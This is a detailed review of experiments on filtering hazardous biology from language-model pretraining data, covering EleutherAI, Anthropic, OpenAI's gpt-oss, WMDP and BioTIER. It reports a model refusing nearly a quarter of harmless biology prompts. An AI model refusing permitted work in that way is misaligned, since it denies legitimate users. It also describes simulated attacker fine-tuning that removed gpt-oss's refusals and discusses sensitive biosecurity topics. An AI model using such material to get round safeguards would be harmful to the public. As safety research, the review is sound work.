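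The discrepancy matters most for the claim that the weak filter doesn't reduce benign capability. In the main results, the weakly filtered model scored only 0.1 of a point below the unfiltered one on MMLU. In the second experiment, the gap was 1.0 point before fine-tuning, or about 5% of the above-chance score, and 2.0 points after, or about 11%. The last figure may be the least reliable, because practice on MMLU-style questions oddly lowered both models' MMLU scores. Still, across the three comparisons, the measured loss from the same filter ranges from 0.1 of a point to slightly more than the main table's figure for the strong filter.

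The strong filter also appears to reduce benign capability more if its score is compared with the higher of the two unfiltered scores. The gap on MMLU grows from 1.7 points to 2.5, which is 12% of the above-chance score. Its drop in the four-test average grows from half a point to 1.8, mostly because of LAMBADA.

### One model for each filter

O'Brien and colleagues report only one training run for each combination of filters, so their results don't show how much scores would vary by chance if the training were repeated. The error bars in their charts reflect repeated attacks on finished models and don't measure variation between training runs.

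The experiment had no repeats, but all four filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on MMLU, whichever of the unfiltered model's two scores is used. If filtering had no effect and luck alone decided the order of the five models, the unfiltered one would still come first about one time in five, so this result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The strong filter seems more likely than not to have caused a real loss of one or two points. For the weak filter, the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of two points.

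Researchers could narrow this range by repeating only the annealing stage. Annealing accounts for one eleventh of the training tokens, so each repetition should take roughly 1,400 processor-hours. The team has released the unfiltered annealing data and the models saved before annealing. Annealing the unfiltered model several times, with the documents in a different order each time, would show how much MMLU and LAMBADA scores vary by chance in that stage, but not how much they vary because of the much longer stage before it.

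A sixth released model might be even more useful for judging how much filtering reduces benign capability. The team trained it with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents. If it matched the unfiltered model's MMLU score and the other filtered models scored lower, that would suggest that overly broad filtering causes the loss. The paper's results table doesn't include this model.

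### Biology without numbers

Because an MMLU average could hide a loss in biology, the team split the test. One part covers the 53 subjects outside biology. The other covers high-school and college biology, without virology and medical genetics. O'Brien and colleagues describe this second part as biologically relevant but benign knowledge that a model ought to keep. It is the experiment's closest measure of adjacent knowledge.

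The paper shows the results of this split only in a bar chart without numerical values, and describes the filters' effects on general capabilities as minor. Readers can't tell whether the biology score fell by one point or three, or compare that fall precisely with those in other subjects. The models and MMLU are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can calculate the figures.

The overall MMLU score allows a rough check of where the strong filter's 1.7-point loss came from. If all 57 subjects counted equally and the entire loss came from the four biological subjects, each of the four would have had to fall by 1.71 × 57 ÷ 4, or about 24 points. That would reduce a score of 49% to the level of random guessing, and the team would have been unlikely to call such a drop minor. Most of the loss must therefore come from other subjects, if it isn't noise.

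The 53 subjects classed as non-biological include professional medicine, clinical knowledge and anatomy, and the filters removed many medical papers. A loss in these subjects would appear as a loss outside biology, although the damage would be to knowledge close to the filtered material. The strong filter may also have slightly lowered scores in many unrelated subjects, for instance because its model saw less scientific text during annealing. Scores for each subject would help to distinguish these explanations.

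### A base model with less to lose

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one size and kind of model. Their models process only text, so the experiment can't show whether filtering affects the interpretation of microscope images or gel photographs. They also skipped instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation, because they had chosen tests of single questions with short answers. A doctor working through a difficult case with a chatbot needs it to combine many facts over a long exchange. Small gaps in its knowledge could matter more in that setting, or the doctor could notice and fill them.

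The models are also weak for their size, which the team attributes to much less training data and almost no tuning of the training settings. In the team's comparison with other open models on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, while OLMo 2 7B scored 58.3% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%. Even the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama's margin over chance is more than twice the unfiltered model's.

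This gap limits what the experiment can show about how much benign capability filtering removes. By this measure, the unfiltered model had learned less than half as much as Llama about this part of biology, so filtering had less to remove. The team recommends training larger and more capable filtered models to see how the effects change with scale.

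## Anthropic's experiment with filter thresholds

O'Brien and colleagues compared a few fixed filters. In the Anthropic experiment, also published in August 2025, Chen and colleagues varied how much a single filter removed and measured target knowledge and benign capability at each setting. At the setting they highlight, filtering lowered the model's score on weapons-related questions by 2.9 percentage points, which was a third of the unfiltered model's small margin above chance. No benign test showed a significant drop.

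Because the filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the experiment can't show how much benign capability a model would lose from filtering biology alone. The target test came from WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no radiological or nuclear questions, so removing nuclear text could further reduce benign capability without lowering the target score. Chen and colleagues don't say which parts of WMDP they used. If they used the biology and chemistry parts, which had 1,520 and 412 questions in the first release, nearly four-fifths of the questions were about biology.

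### How a threshold becomes a curve

A lower classifier threshold removes everything that a higher one would, plus more. Each threshold produces a different corpus, so it needs its own model, pretrained from scratch. Chen and colleagues compared each filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart and plotted each comparison as a point, with the relative score on a benign test on the horizontal axis and the relative score on the target test on the vertical axis.

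An unfiltered model sits at 1 on both axes. Lowering the threshold should move the points down, because the models lose knowledge of weapons, and perhaps also to the left, because they lose other knowledge. The points would form a vertical line if the filter were perfectly selective, and something closer to a diagonal if it couldn't tell weapons research from ordinary biology.

The slope of the curve shows how much benign capability is lost when filtering removes a little more target knowledge, and there is good reason to expect this loss to grow. The highest-scoring documents are those the classifier rates most likely to be targets, so a high threshold should remove mostly real targets. As the threshold falls, harmless documents make up more of what the filter discards. A small loss at the start of the curve is therefore weak evidence that later losses will also be small.

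Chen and colleagues drew such curves for three versions of their filter. They plotted target knowledge against performance on chemistry and biology questions because overly aggressive filtering did the most damage there. They then ran the full set of benign tests on their chosen version, which used only the small fine-tuned classifier.

### Scoring prose and code

The benign tests covered MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions separately, mathematics, prose and code. For the multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues showed the model a few solved examples before each question and calculated the relative score from accuracy above chance.

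Prose and code have no answer options, so for these they measured perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so they reversed the scale:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raises the perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the ratio is 1.02 and the score is 0.98. As on multiple-choice tests, a score of 1 means no change, and a score above 1 means the filtered model did better. Other scores aren't comparable between the two scales. A score of 0 on a multiple-choice test means the model does no better than guessing, but on prose it means that perplexity has doubled, and a model whose perplexity has gone from 10 to 20 can still predict a great deal of English.

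Perplexity is also a poor way to find gaps in specialised knowledge. Suppose one token in a thousand in a prose sample is a biomedical term, and the filtered model gives each of those terms half the probability that the unfiltered model does. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by about 0.07% and the score is 0.9993, which would look like no loss on the chart.

### The 33% figure

With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on the target test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above. Dividing 5.8 by 8.7 gives a relative score of 0.67, which corresponds to the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report.

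Both descriptions are correct, but "a 33% reduction" sounds as if the filter removed a large part of the model's dangerous knowledge, while "a fall of 2.9 points" sounds like almost nothing. A reader who misses the words "relative to chance" may also think that accuracy fell by 33 points, or by a third of its original value. The percentage is the better measure of how well the filter worked on this model, because a model can't lose the points it would earn by guessing. The fall in points is small partly because the model scored little above chance without the filter.

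If we assume, crudely, that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% means that it would know about 116 of 1,000 answers and guess the other 884. The filtered model's 30.8% means that it would know about 77, so filtering would have removed about 39 of the 116 known answers.

Some of the points above chance probably don't reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, well above what Anthropic's unfiltered model scored on its target test. If the model had learned to use this shortcut even slightly, filtering out weapons research wouldn't remove it. Suppose 3 of the 8.7 points came from such shortcuts. The filter would then have removed 2.9 of the remaining 5.7 points, about half of the actual knowledge. The 33% figure could therefore understate the filter's effect.

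Chen and colleagues give both accuracies with a margin of ±0.4 points. If the true values could lie anywhere within those margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. They don't explain what the margin measures, but it is too narrow to be the ordinary sampling error from asking each question once. A margin that small would take about 14,000 questions, more than three times as many as WMDP has. It might come from repeating the test with different solved examples in the prompt. It would then leave out the variation between training runs, which was also the main thing missing from the EleutherAI results.

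The choice of threshold adds some uncertainty. Chen and colleagues present 0.939 as one setting among several and don't say how they picked it. If they picked it because its scores looked good, luck probably contributed to those scores, and a repeat with newly trained models would tend to give slightly worse results.

### The benign scores

At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the five benign tests. Across all the thresholds they tried, filtering didn't seem to hurt performance on four of the five. On the fifth, mathematics, it lowered scores at some thresholds and raised them at others.

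That pattern looks more like noise than damage. Since a lower threshold removes everything a higher one does, a real loss should grow, or at least not shrink, as the threshold falls. Removing text about weapons also seems unlikely to affect mathematical ability much. The erratic results are mainly useful as a warning about how far a single point on these curves can stray by chance.

Of the five tests, only the chemistry and biology questions are aimed at knowledge adjacent to the filtered material. Prose, code and mathematics have little to do with that material, and the MMLU average dilutes the benchmark's biology questions. "No significant drop" on the chemistry and biology questions is a weaker finding than it may seem. If there were 750 questions and the unfiltered model scored 40%, each model's score would have a sampling error of about 1.8 points. Even with both models answering the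 same questions, the test could miss a real loss of two points, which would be 13% of the unfiltered model's score above chance.

This test is also somewhat circular, because the harmless examples that Chen and colleagues used to compare their classifiers came from the same MMLU subjects. The result is good evidence that the filter spares exam-style chemistry and biology, but weaker evidence that it spares text with far more in common with the targets, such as a clinical paper on viral haemorrhagic fever.

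Anthropic says that filtering generally doesn't seem to hurt chemistry and biology, but also that these subjects suffer most when filtering is too aggressive. The two statements are in tension, but both can be true if the loss appeared only at the lowest thresholds, or mainly with the filter versions Anthropic rejected, or if it was small enough to dismiss. Anthropic published the curves as charts and gives exact accuracies only for the target test at 0.939, so it is hard to judge the size of the loss at harsher settings, which is probably the most useful number in the experiment for anyone deciding how much biology to filter.

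### A medium model with little to lose

Chen and colleagues describe the model only as "medium" in size, without giving its number of parameters or the amount of text it trained on. Nothing in the write-up indicates that the model was close in ability to Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, so the results may not apply to Claude.

The target score suggests that it wasn't. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones. Yi-34B, with 34 billion parameters, scored 76.3% and 45.8%. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is low whichever parts of WMDP the company used. If the questions were mostly biological, it beat chance by about a fifth as much as Zephyr did.

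As in the EleutherAI experiment, the model had learned little specialist biology, so it couldn't lose much of it, whether dangerous or benign. Anthropic's result shows that a filter can remove a little of the target knowledge from such a model with little loss of benign capability. At the chosen setting, two-thirds of the above-chance score remained. The result doesn't show how much benign capability a model would lose if a filter removed most of the target knowledge, which is what a developer worried about weapons would want.

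A later experiment gives some idea of the effect of removing a broader range of text. *Beyond Data Filtering*, which shares an author with the Anthropic study, describes training small models (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles a classifier had labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment, because these were the most likely to contain biology content despite their different label. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and the losses are averages over three runs.

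Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting text on culture, geography, history and society, because they had spent more of their training on it. The weakly filtered model was already worse than the unfiltered one on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it had seen all the articles on those subjects. The unfiltered model had evidently learned some medicine and chemistry from the biology articles. The strict filter removed more biology, but disproportionately harmed performance on these neighbouring subjects.

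These filters removed whole school subjects, which no weapons filter is meant to do, and a model trained on no medicine can be expected to do badly on it. The weak filter's result is more informative because it shows that filtering can also harm knowledge of subjects the filter did not remove. It also shows that scores on general tests can improve while knowledge of adjacent subjects gets worse. *Beyond Data Filtering* could measure this only as loss on text, because its models were too small for meaningful scores on WMDP.

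### The two experiments on one scale

On the relative scale, the Anthropic filter removed less target knowledge than either of EleutherAI's main filters:

| Filter | Unfiltered accuracy on the target test | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold 0.939 | 33.7% | 2.9 | 33% | No significant drop |
| EleutherAI, strong | 43.0% | 7.6 | 42% | 9% of above-chance score lost |
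| EleutherAI, weak | 43.0% | 9.0 | 50% | 0.5% of above-chance score lost |

EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored twice as many points above chance as Anthropic's, so its filters removed about three times as many points even though the percentage reductions were fairly close. EleutherAI's test also contained only biology questions and left out the easily guessed ones, so a given score on it is better evidence of knowledge.

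The table does not show a trade-off curve running from Anthropic's gentle filter to EleutherAI's strong one, because EleutherAI's weak filter removed the most target knowledge and barely lowered the MMLU score in the main results. The drop was larger in EleutherAI's second set of scores. The models, corpora and replacement text also differed. Plotting a trade-off curve would require one well-trained model design, several thresholds, more than one run at each threshold, and fully published scores for adjacent subjects.

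## gpt-oss and other released models trained on filtered data

The controlled experiments used weak models that few people would choose for expert work. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are far more capable, and OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for hazardous biology. They do well on health and science tests. But OpenAI did not release an unfiltered version for comparison or publish any measured loss from the filtering. The models show that a developer can build a capable model on filtered data, but not how much the filtering reduced benign capability.

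### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight, text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

The training corpus contained trillions of tokens and emphasized science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Like Anthropic's filter, these also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

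Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Downsampling reduces the whole source, including harmless papers, whereas a filter is meant to remove only the dangerous documents. Halving how often the models encounter rare facts could push those facts below the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed. So if gpt-oss did lose some ordinary biology knowledge, the downsampling is at least as plausible a cause as the filter.

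The factor of two is the only figure OpenAI gives for either measure. OpenAI doesn't name the datasets or give their size. Neither document reports how much text the filter removed, how it identified dangerous documents, or how often it was wrong.

### Scores in health, science and biology

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed models on HealthBench, which grades replies in realistic conversations about health, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI reports these HealthBench scores, and OpenAI the GPQA ones, all in percent:

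| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 | 81.4 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | not given |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 | 71.5 |

The larger gpt-oss model nearly matches o3 on HealthBench and beats o4-mini by 7.5 points, a lead that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* points out. On HealthBench Consensus, a subset that several physicians validated, it scores slightly below both o4-mini and o3-mini.

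On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b also scored lower than o4-mini, answering 16.8% correctly without web access, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes this gap to size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. That is probably right, because a weapons filter should barely affect general trivia. A similar gap on questions about viruses would be much harder to explain, because smaller size and filtering would both be expected to lower the score.

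The specialised biology tests are proxies for skills that could help someone make a weapon, but many of the questions concern ordinary laboratory work. In one test, OpenAI asked the models 108 questions, each about how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure. Every model scored below the median expert, who got 42%. Every model also scored below the 80th-percentile expert, who got 36.4%, on TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from 52 procedures that scientists had used and that can't be found online. But on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, all the models beat the average human score of 40%. o3 scored highest on all three tests.

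gpt-oss compares more favourably with other companies' open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did significantly better on TroubleshootingBench than three large Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the other biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss. None of them is an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so these comparisons don't measure the filter's effect.

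### Other differences that move the scores

OpenAI's own results show that other differences between models can change scores by far more than the point or two by which filtering may have lowered scores in the controlled experiments.

GPT-4o's training data presumably went through the same filters as gpt-oss's, since OpenAI built those filters for GPT-4o. But gpt-oss-120b scores 25.6 points higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench, and 15.1 points higher than the smaller gpt-oss model, whose data was filtered the same way. A single model's score also depends heavily on how long it reasons. With the same knowledge in its weights, gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at the lowest of its three reasoning settings and 80.1% at the highest.

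On a version of MMLU that professionals translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averages 81.3% and o4-mini averages 85.2%. This gap has nothing to do with biology, and the most likely explanations are the models' size and the mix of languages in their training data. A gap of that size on a biology test could also have causes other than data filtering.

Training after pretraining also makes the effect of filtering harder to measure. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on problems from science, mathematics and other fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This can make a model much better at using what it knows, which can hide gaps in its knowledge. A smaller model trained on text written by a larger one (a practice called distillation) may also learn some of the filtered knowledge from that text. OpenAI also gave the models a web browser in several of the biology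 tests, so they could look up facts they had never learned.

For these reasons, the 7.5-point lead over o4-mini on HealthBench doesn't show that filtering is harmless to medical knowledge, and the 1.3-point deficit on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that filtering harmed knowledge of science. The scores do rule out an enormous loss, because a model that had learned almost no medicine could hardly come within about two points of o3 on HealthBench, however well OpenAI trained it after pretraining.

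### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues did try to find out whether having less biology in the training data had hurt gpt-oss. They started from the observation that gpt-oss and o4-mini get similar scores on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way. If the missing text mattered, o4-mini should therefore have done better on biology. (The paper's wording makes gpt-oss the expected winner, which looks like a slip.)

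Refusals could have distorted the result, so the team gave o4-mini the same extra training that had stopped gpt-oss from refusing requests. The team then compared the two models on biology, judged that gpt-oss was "not off trend", and concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the paper, the difference between the two models' biology data was the downsampling, but it doesn't say whether OpenAI also ran the GPT-4o filters on o4-mini's corpus. If OpenAI did, both models lack mostly the same documents, so comparing them can't show the effect of removing those documents. Wallace and colleagues still discuss the result as one about filtering.

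The comparison also assumes that the two models are about equally capable in general. In its independent tests, Artificial Analysis (2025) placed gpt-oss-120b behind o4-mini, although it found no area where gpt-oss-120b was particularly weak. If gpt-oss is the weaker model overall, equal biology scores would mean it does better in biology than expected from its general ability. Two models are too few to establish how biology scores usually vary with general ability.

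Losses as small as those O'Brien and colleagues measured on MMLU would have been hard to detect on these tests. A score of 30% on the 52 questions of TroubleshootingBench has a standard error of about six percentage points, and a score of 40% on the 108 procedure questions has a standard error of nearly five.

### A null result that could mean two things

If the downsampling and the filter did leave gpt-oss's biology scores unchanged, OpenAI may have removed only dangerous details, which the tests don't cover. Or it may have removed too little to make much difference, in which case the model also kept most of the target knowledge. Good scores in ordinary biology fit both explanations, but only the first would suggest that filtering can remove dangerous knowledge without reducing benign capability.

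The second explanation is worth taking seriously because OpenAI uses these tests to estimate how much a model could help with a biological weapon. Virology troubleshooting is close to what a biothreat filter targets, and the gpt-oss models did well on it. Wallace and colleagues write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They find this somewhat reassuring, suggesting that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

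Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a score on the knowledge the filter targeted from an otherwise identical model trained without filtering. OpenAI didn't publish one. It did use WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, but as training data in an experiment that simulated an attack on the finished model.

In that experiment, Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss-120b further with reinforcement learning, giving it a web browser and biology problems from experts. Its scores rose on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it remained below o3 on most of them. The experiment helps show how dangerous the released model could become, but it reveals little about what the filter took out because the team didn't put any of the removed text back.

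They mention that this option might produce further gains. OpenAI could also use it to study the filter with fairly little compute, by continuing to pretrain one copy of gpt-oss on the removed documents and another copy on the same amount of other biology text. If the first copy improved more on questions about weapons-related biology, the filter had probably removed some target knowledge. If it also improved more on clinical virology, the filter had probably removed benign knowledge too. The results would be rough because text seen late in training has an outsized influence.

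Comparing a gpt-oss model with an unfiltered but otherwise identical version would give a better answer, and the smaller model would be enough. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, about 134 times as many as one of EleutherAI's runs, while gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer than the larger model. Training an unfiltered gpt-oss-20b would therefore have added roughly a tenth to the processor-hours used for the pair. It would have been far more capable than any model in the controlled experiments, and OpenAI could have kept its weights private.

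### What other developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted a lack of precise accounts of filtering, and OpenAI's papers on gpt-oss only partly address this. The papers identify which filters OpenAI reused and give a rough figure for the downsampling, but they don't give enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the filter or estimate its false positives.

Anthropic reportedly filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, a closed model from 2025. However, O'Brien and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic applied stricter security measures as a precaution. That decision concerns the knowledge that remained in the model, so it does not show how much benign capability any filtering removed.

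According to Wallace and colleagues, Google and Meta estimated the possible harm from recent releases of their open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, by measuring how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates can't show the effect of a filter, because a model may refuse a question it could answer or attempt one it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Without training an unfiltered twin, a developer could still publish the share of each data source that its filter removed and have biologists check a random sample of the removed documents. Readers could then roughly estimate how much ordinary biology the model never saw. Without those figures, they can't tell whether a developer that says it filtered its data removed a tenth of the corpus, as in EleutherAI's experiment, or a few thousand papers. A capable model is much stronger evidence that filtering does little harm to benign capability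 if the filter removed a tenth of the corpus.

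## Where threat-proxy tests overlap with ordinary virology

Biologists who checked a sample of removed documents would first have to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer releasing a real model would need to make that decision carefully. They didn't try to make it themselves and used WMDP-Bio as their target. But some WMDP-Bio questions cover things that a virology student or a gene therapist has to know. When filtering lowers the score, part of the apparent safety gain may therefore be a loss of legitimate knowledge.

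### Six categories of questions

To choose topics for WMDP-Bio's stand-in questions, Li and colleagues broke the development of a biological weapon into stages, from the first idea to building and testing, and looked for biology relevant to each stage that was safe to publish. The 1,520 biology questions in the first release fall into six categories:

- viral vector research, on viruses that scientists have altered to carry genes into cells (345 questions)
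- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful (281)
- dual-use virology (240)
- expanding access, which includes ways around the controls on obtaining pathogens (152)
- reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic code, and the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism (502 between them)

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more judged whether it was too sensitive to publish.

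The six categories also shaped the two sets of PubMed papers from which O'Brien and colleagues built their filter. Li and colleagues had collected a "forget" set of papers with target knowledge and a "retain" set of general papers for use in unlearning. They used keywords based on the six categories to keep near-target papers out of the retain set, so even a harmless paper about viral vectors was unlikely to become an example of harmless biology. The filter therefore had few if any expert-labelled examples of vector research that it should keep.

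### What a gene therapist has to know

O'Brien and colleagues print sample questions from the test. One is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone developing a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy has to know the answer, because mature muscle cells rarely divide. Another is about the difficulty of building a genetic system for viruses with large genomes. Vaccine researchers use such systems to make weakened strains and to find out what individual viral genes do.

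Other questions have fewer legitimate uses. One sample question is about what makes a bioterrorist agent effective, which a doctor or vaccine developer seldom needs to know. The overlap with ordinary virology therefore probably varies widely between categories, and a single WMDP-Bio score doesn't show that variation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that vector research has medical benefits, such as gene therapy. They included it in their test because they thought wide public access to information about vectors was unlikely to provide much value and could be harmful. That may be right about the public, but researchers and students use the same models, and some of them need the information.

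The filter's blocklist contains the same overlap. Three of the 100 randomly chosen blocklist terms that O'Brien and colleagues published are names for versions of adeno-associated virus. Gene therapists remove this small virus's own genes and use it to carry working ones into the eye, liver or muscle. Two blocklist terms are enough to flag a document, so the strongly filtered corpus would exclude a paper comparing two of these versions as treatments for blindness.

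### How a loss of virology counts as safety

On the 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, the weakly filtered model scored 9 percentage points below the unfiltered one, or about 78 fewer right answers. Viral vectors and dual-use virology made up 38% of the questions in the first release. If the shortened test kept those proportions and the losses were spread evenly, about 30 of the 78 lost answers came from these two categories. Some of the 30 would involve knowledge that only a few specialists need, and others would resemble the question about non-dividing cells, but all 78 count as successful removal in the experiment.

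The benign biology score leaves out the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions from it because of "significant overlap" with WMDP-Bio. The two subjects count only towards the overall MMLU average, where they can have little effect.

There is good reason to exclude virology from the benign score. A team can't sensibly treat the same knowledge as something to both remove and keep, and any filter that worked would have looked damaging. But the reported loss then omits the field that filtering is most likely to damage. A separate virology score would have let readers decide how much of the loss there to count against the filter. The case for excluding medical genetics seems weaker, since it is largely about inherited disease.

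The clearest published evidence of the overlap is the steep fall in virology scores after unlearning. Li and colleagues measured it in two chat models that they had trained to lose the knowledge in the forget papers:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3% | 22.9% | 64.6% |
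| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 56.6% | 88.2% |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9% | 27.7% | 81.9% |

Zephyr lost all of its above-chance score on virology, and Yi lost about 91%. Li and colleagues call the lost material "introductory virology" and say their method removes too much.

Filtering probably does less damage than this. The unlearning method disrupts a model's processing of anything that resembles the forget papers, whereas a filtered model can still learn virology from the documents that remain. The team also used Wikipedia articles, rather than its own general biology papers, as the text on which the model had to stay unchanged, because unlearning worked better when that text was clearly different from the forget papers. With more similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget, which suggests that the target is hard to separate from the biology around it.

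### Why some loss may be the right price

A stand-in test is useful only if it tracks the knowledge it stands in for, and it can hardly do that without covering related subjects. Li and colleagues have some evidence that their test tracks this knowledge. While writing it, they set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both chat models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. With 122 questions, a score near 65% has a sampling error of more than four points, but unlearning lowered the scores by far more than that.

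The two scores may have fallen together because the sensitive knowledge depends on the ordinary virology in the public questions, in which case a developer can't remove one without losing much of the other. Or the unlearning method may have disrupted everything that looked like virology, in which case a more precise method might have spared the ordinary part. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used unlearning, so it doesn't show that the two scores would fall together under filtering.

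A developer may reasonably accept some unavoidable loss in virology. Few users of a general-purpose model will ask about viral vectors, and most of those who do can read the papers or use another model. A successful biological attack, however, could kill a very large number of people. On this view, a narrow loss in virology is an intended tradeoff, and the developer mainly needs to measure and report it.

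Li and colleagues suggest reducing that loss by giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the original model. This works for unlearning because the original still exists, but a developer that filters its pretraining data has no unfiltered model to offer unless it pays for a second training run. Li and colleagues also wrote chemistry questions for the benchmark but didn't apply unlearning to chemistry, because they were less sure that the reduction in risk was worth the damage to general capabilities.

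### BioTIER's three sets

A developer could instead filter a narrower range of material. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing biological knowledge more finely and applying a different policy to each part. Most of the team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also contributed to WMDP. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, and the reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds.

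| Set | Prompts | Some of the topics | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Evading controls on dangerous materials; producing pathogens on a large scale | Remove from pretraining data; refuse almost everyone |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Reverse genetics; measuring viruses in the laboratory; animal models of severe disease | Allow for verified scientists |
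| Related biology | 144 | Virus life cycles; vaccines and treatments; epidemiology; immunology | Answer everyone |

Under this scheme, much of the knowledge WMDP-Bio targets would stay in the training data. Reverse genetics has its own category in WMDP-Bio, but Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about it, so the model would have to learn it. Basic virology would be open to everyone. A filter that followed their recommendation should harm a virology student much less than the EleutherAI filters, which discarded reviews and clinical studies because of their vocabulary.

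The middle set is a problem for open-weight models, however, because nobody can verify the users of a model that anyone can download. The developer must either leave reverse genetics in the model for everyone or remove it for everyone, including vaccine researchers. BioTIER's policy suits a company that controls access to its model, but the argument for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, where the developer has no such control.

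The most restricted set also covers some ordinary science. It includes 25 prompts on how viruses enter cells, 21 on how pathogens escape the immune system and 10 on where genes can be stably inserted into viruses that infect mammals, which together make up more than a fifth of the set. Vaccine designers study cell entry and immune escape, and gene therapists need to know how much genetic material a virus can carry and where to put it. Marshall and colleagues sort prompts partly by level of detail, putting conceptual questions about virus biology in the open set and requests for specific engineering help in the restricted one.

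That distinction is easier to apply to a prompt than to a document. A prompt often shows what the user wants to do, but a research paper on cell entry may serve a vaccine project and a weapons project equally well. It may also explain basic virus biology in its introduction and give restricted detail in its results. BioTIER has no labelled documents for training a filter.

Even with questions, current models have trouble separating the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the two restricted sets, at 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly on topics close to the boundary. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of them also answered most of the dangerous ones.

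Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are more encouraging. Between May and July 2026, the share of restricted prompts it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Google evidently found a way to block more without blocking much more ordinary biology. But its safeguards examine one request at a time, while a pretraining filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents at low cost.

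### Tiers for pathogen data

BioTIER sorts knowledge by topic and detail, while *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data by what a model could learn from it. The proposal concerns newly created laboratory data, such as genetic sequences and measurements of how proteins behave, for specialised biological models. It doesn't cover the web pages and published papers that language models learn from, but the same principle could apply to them.

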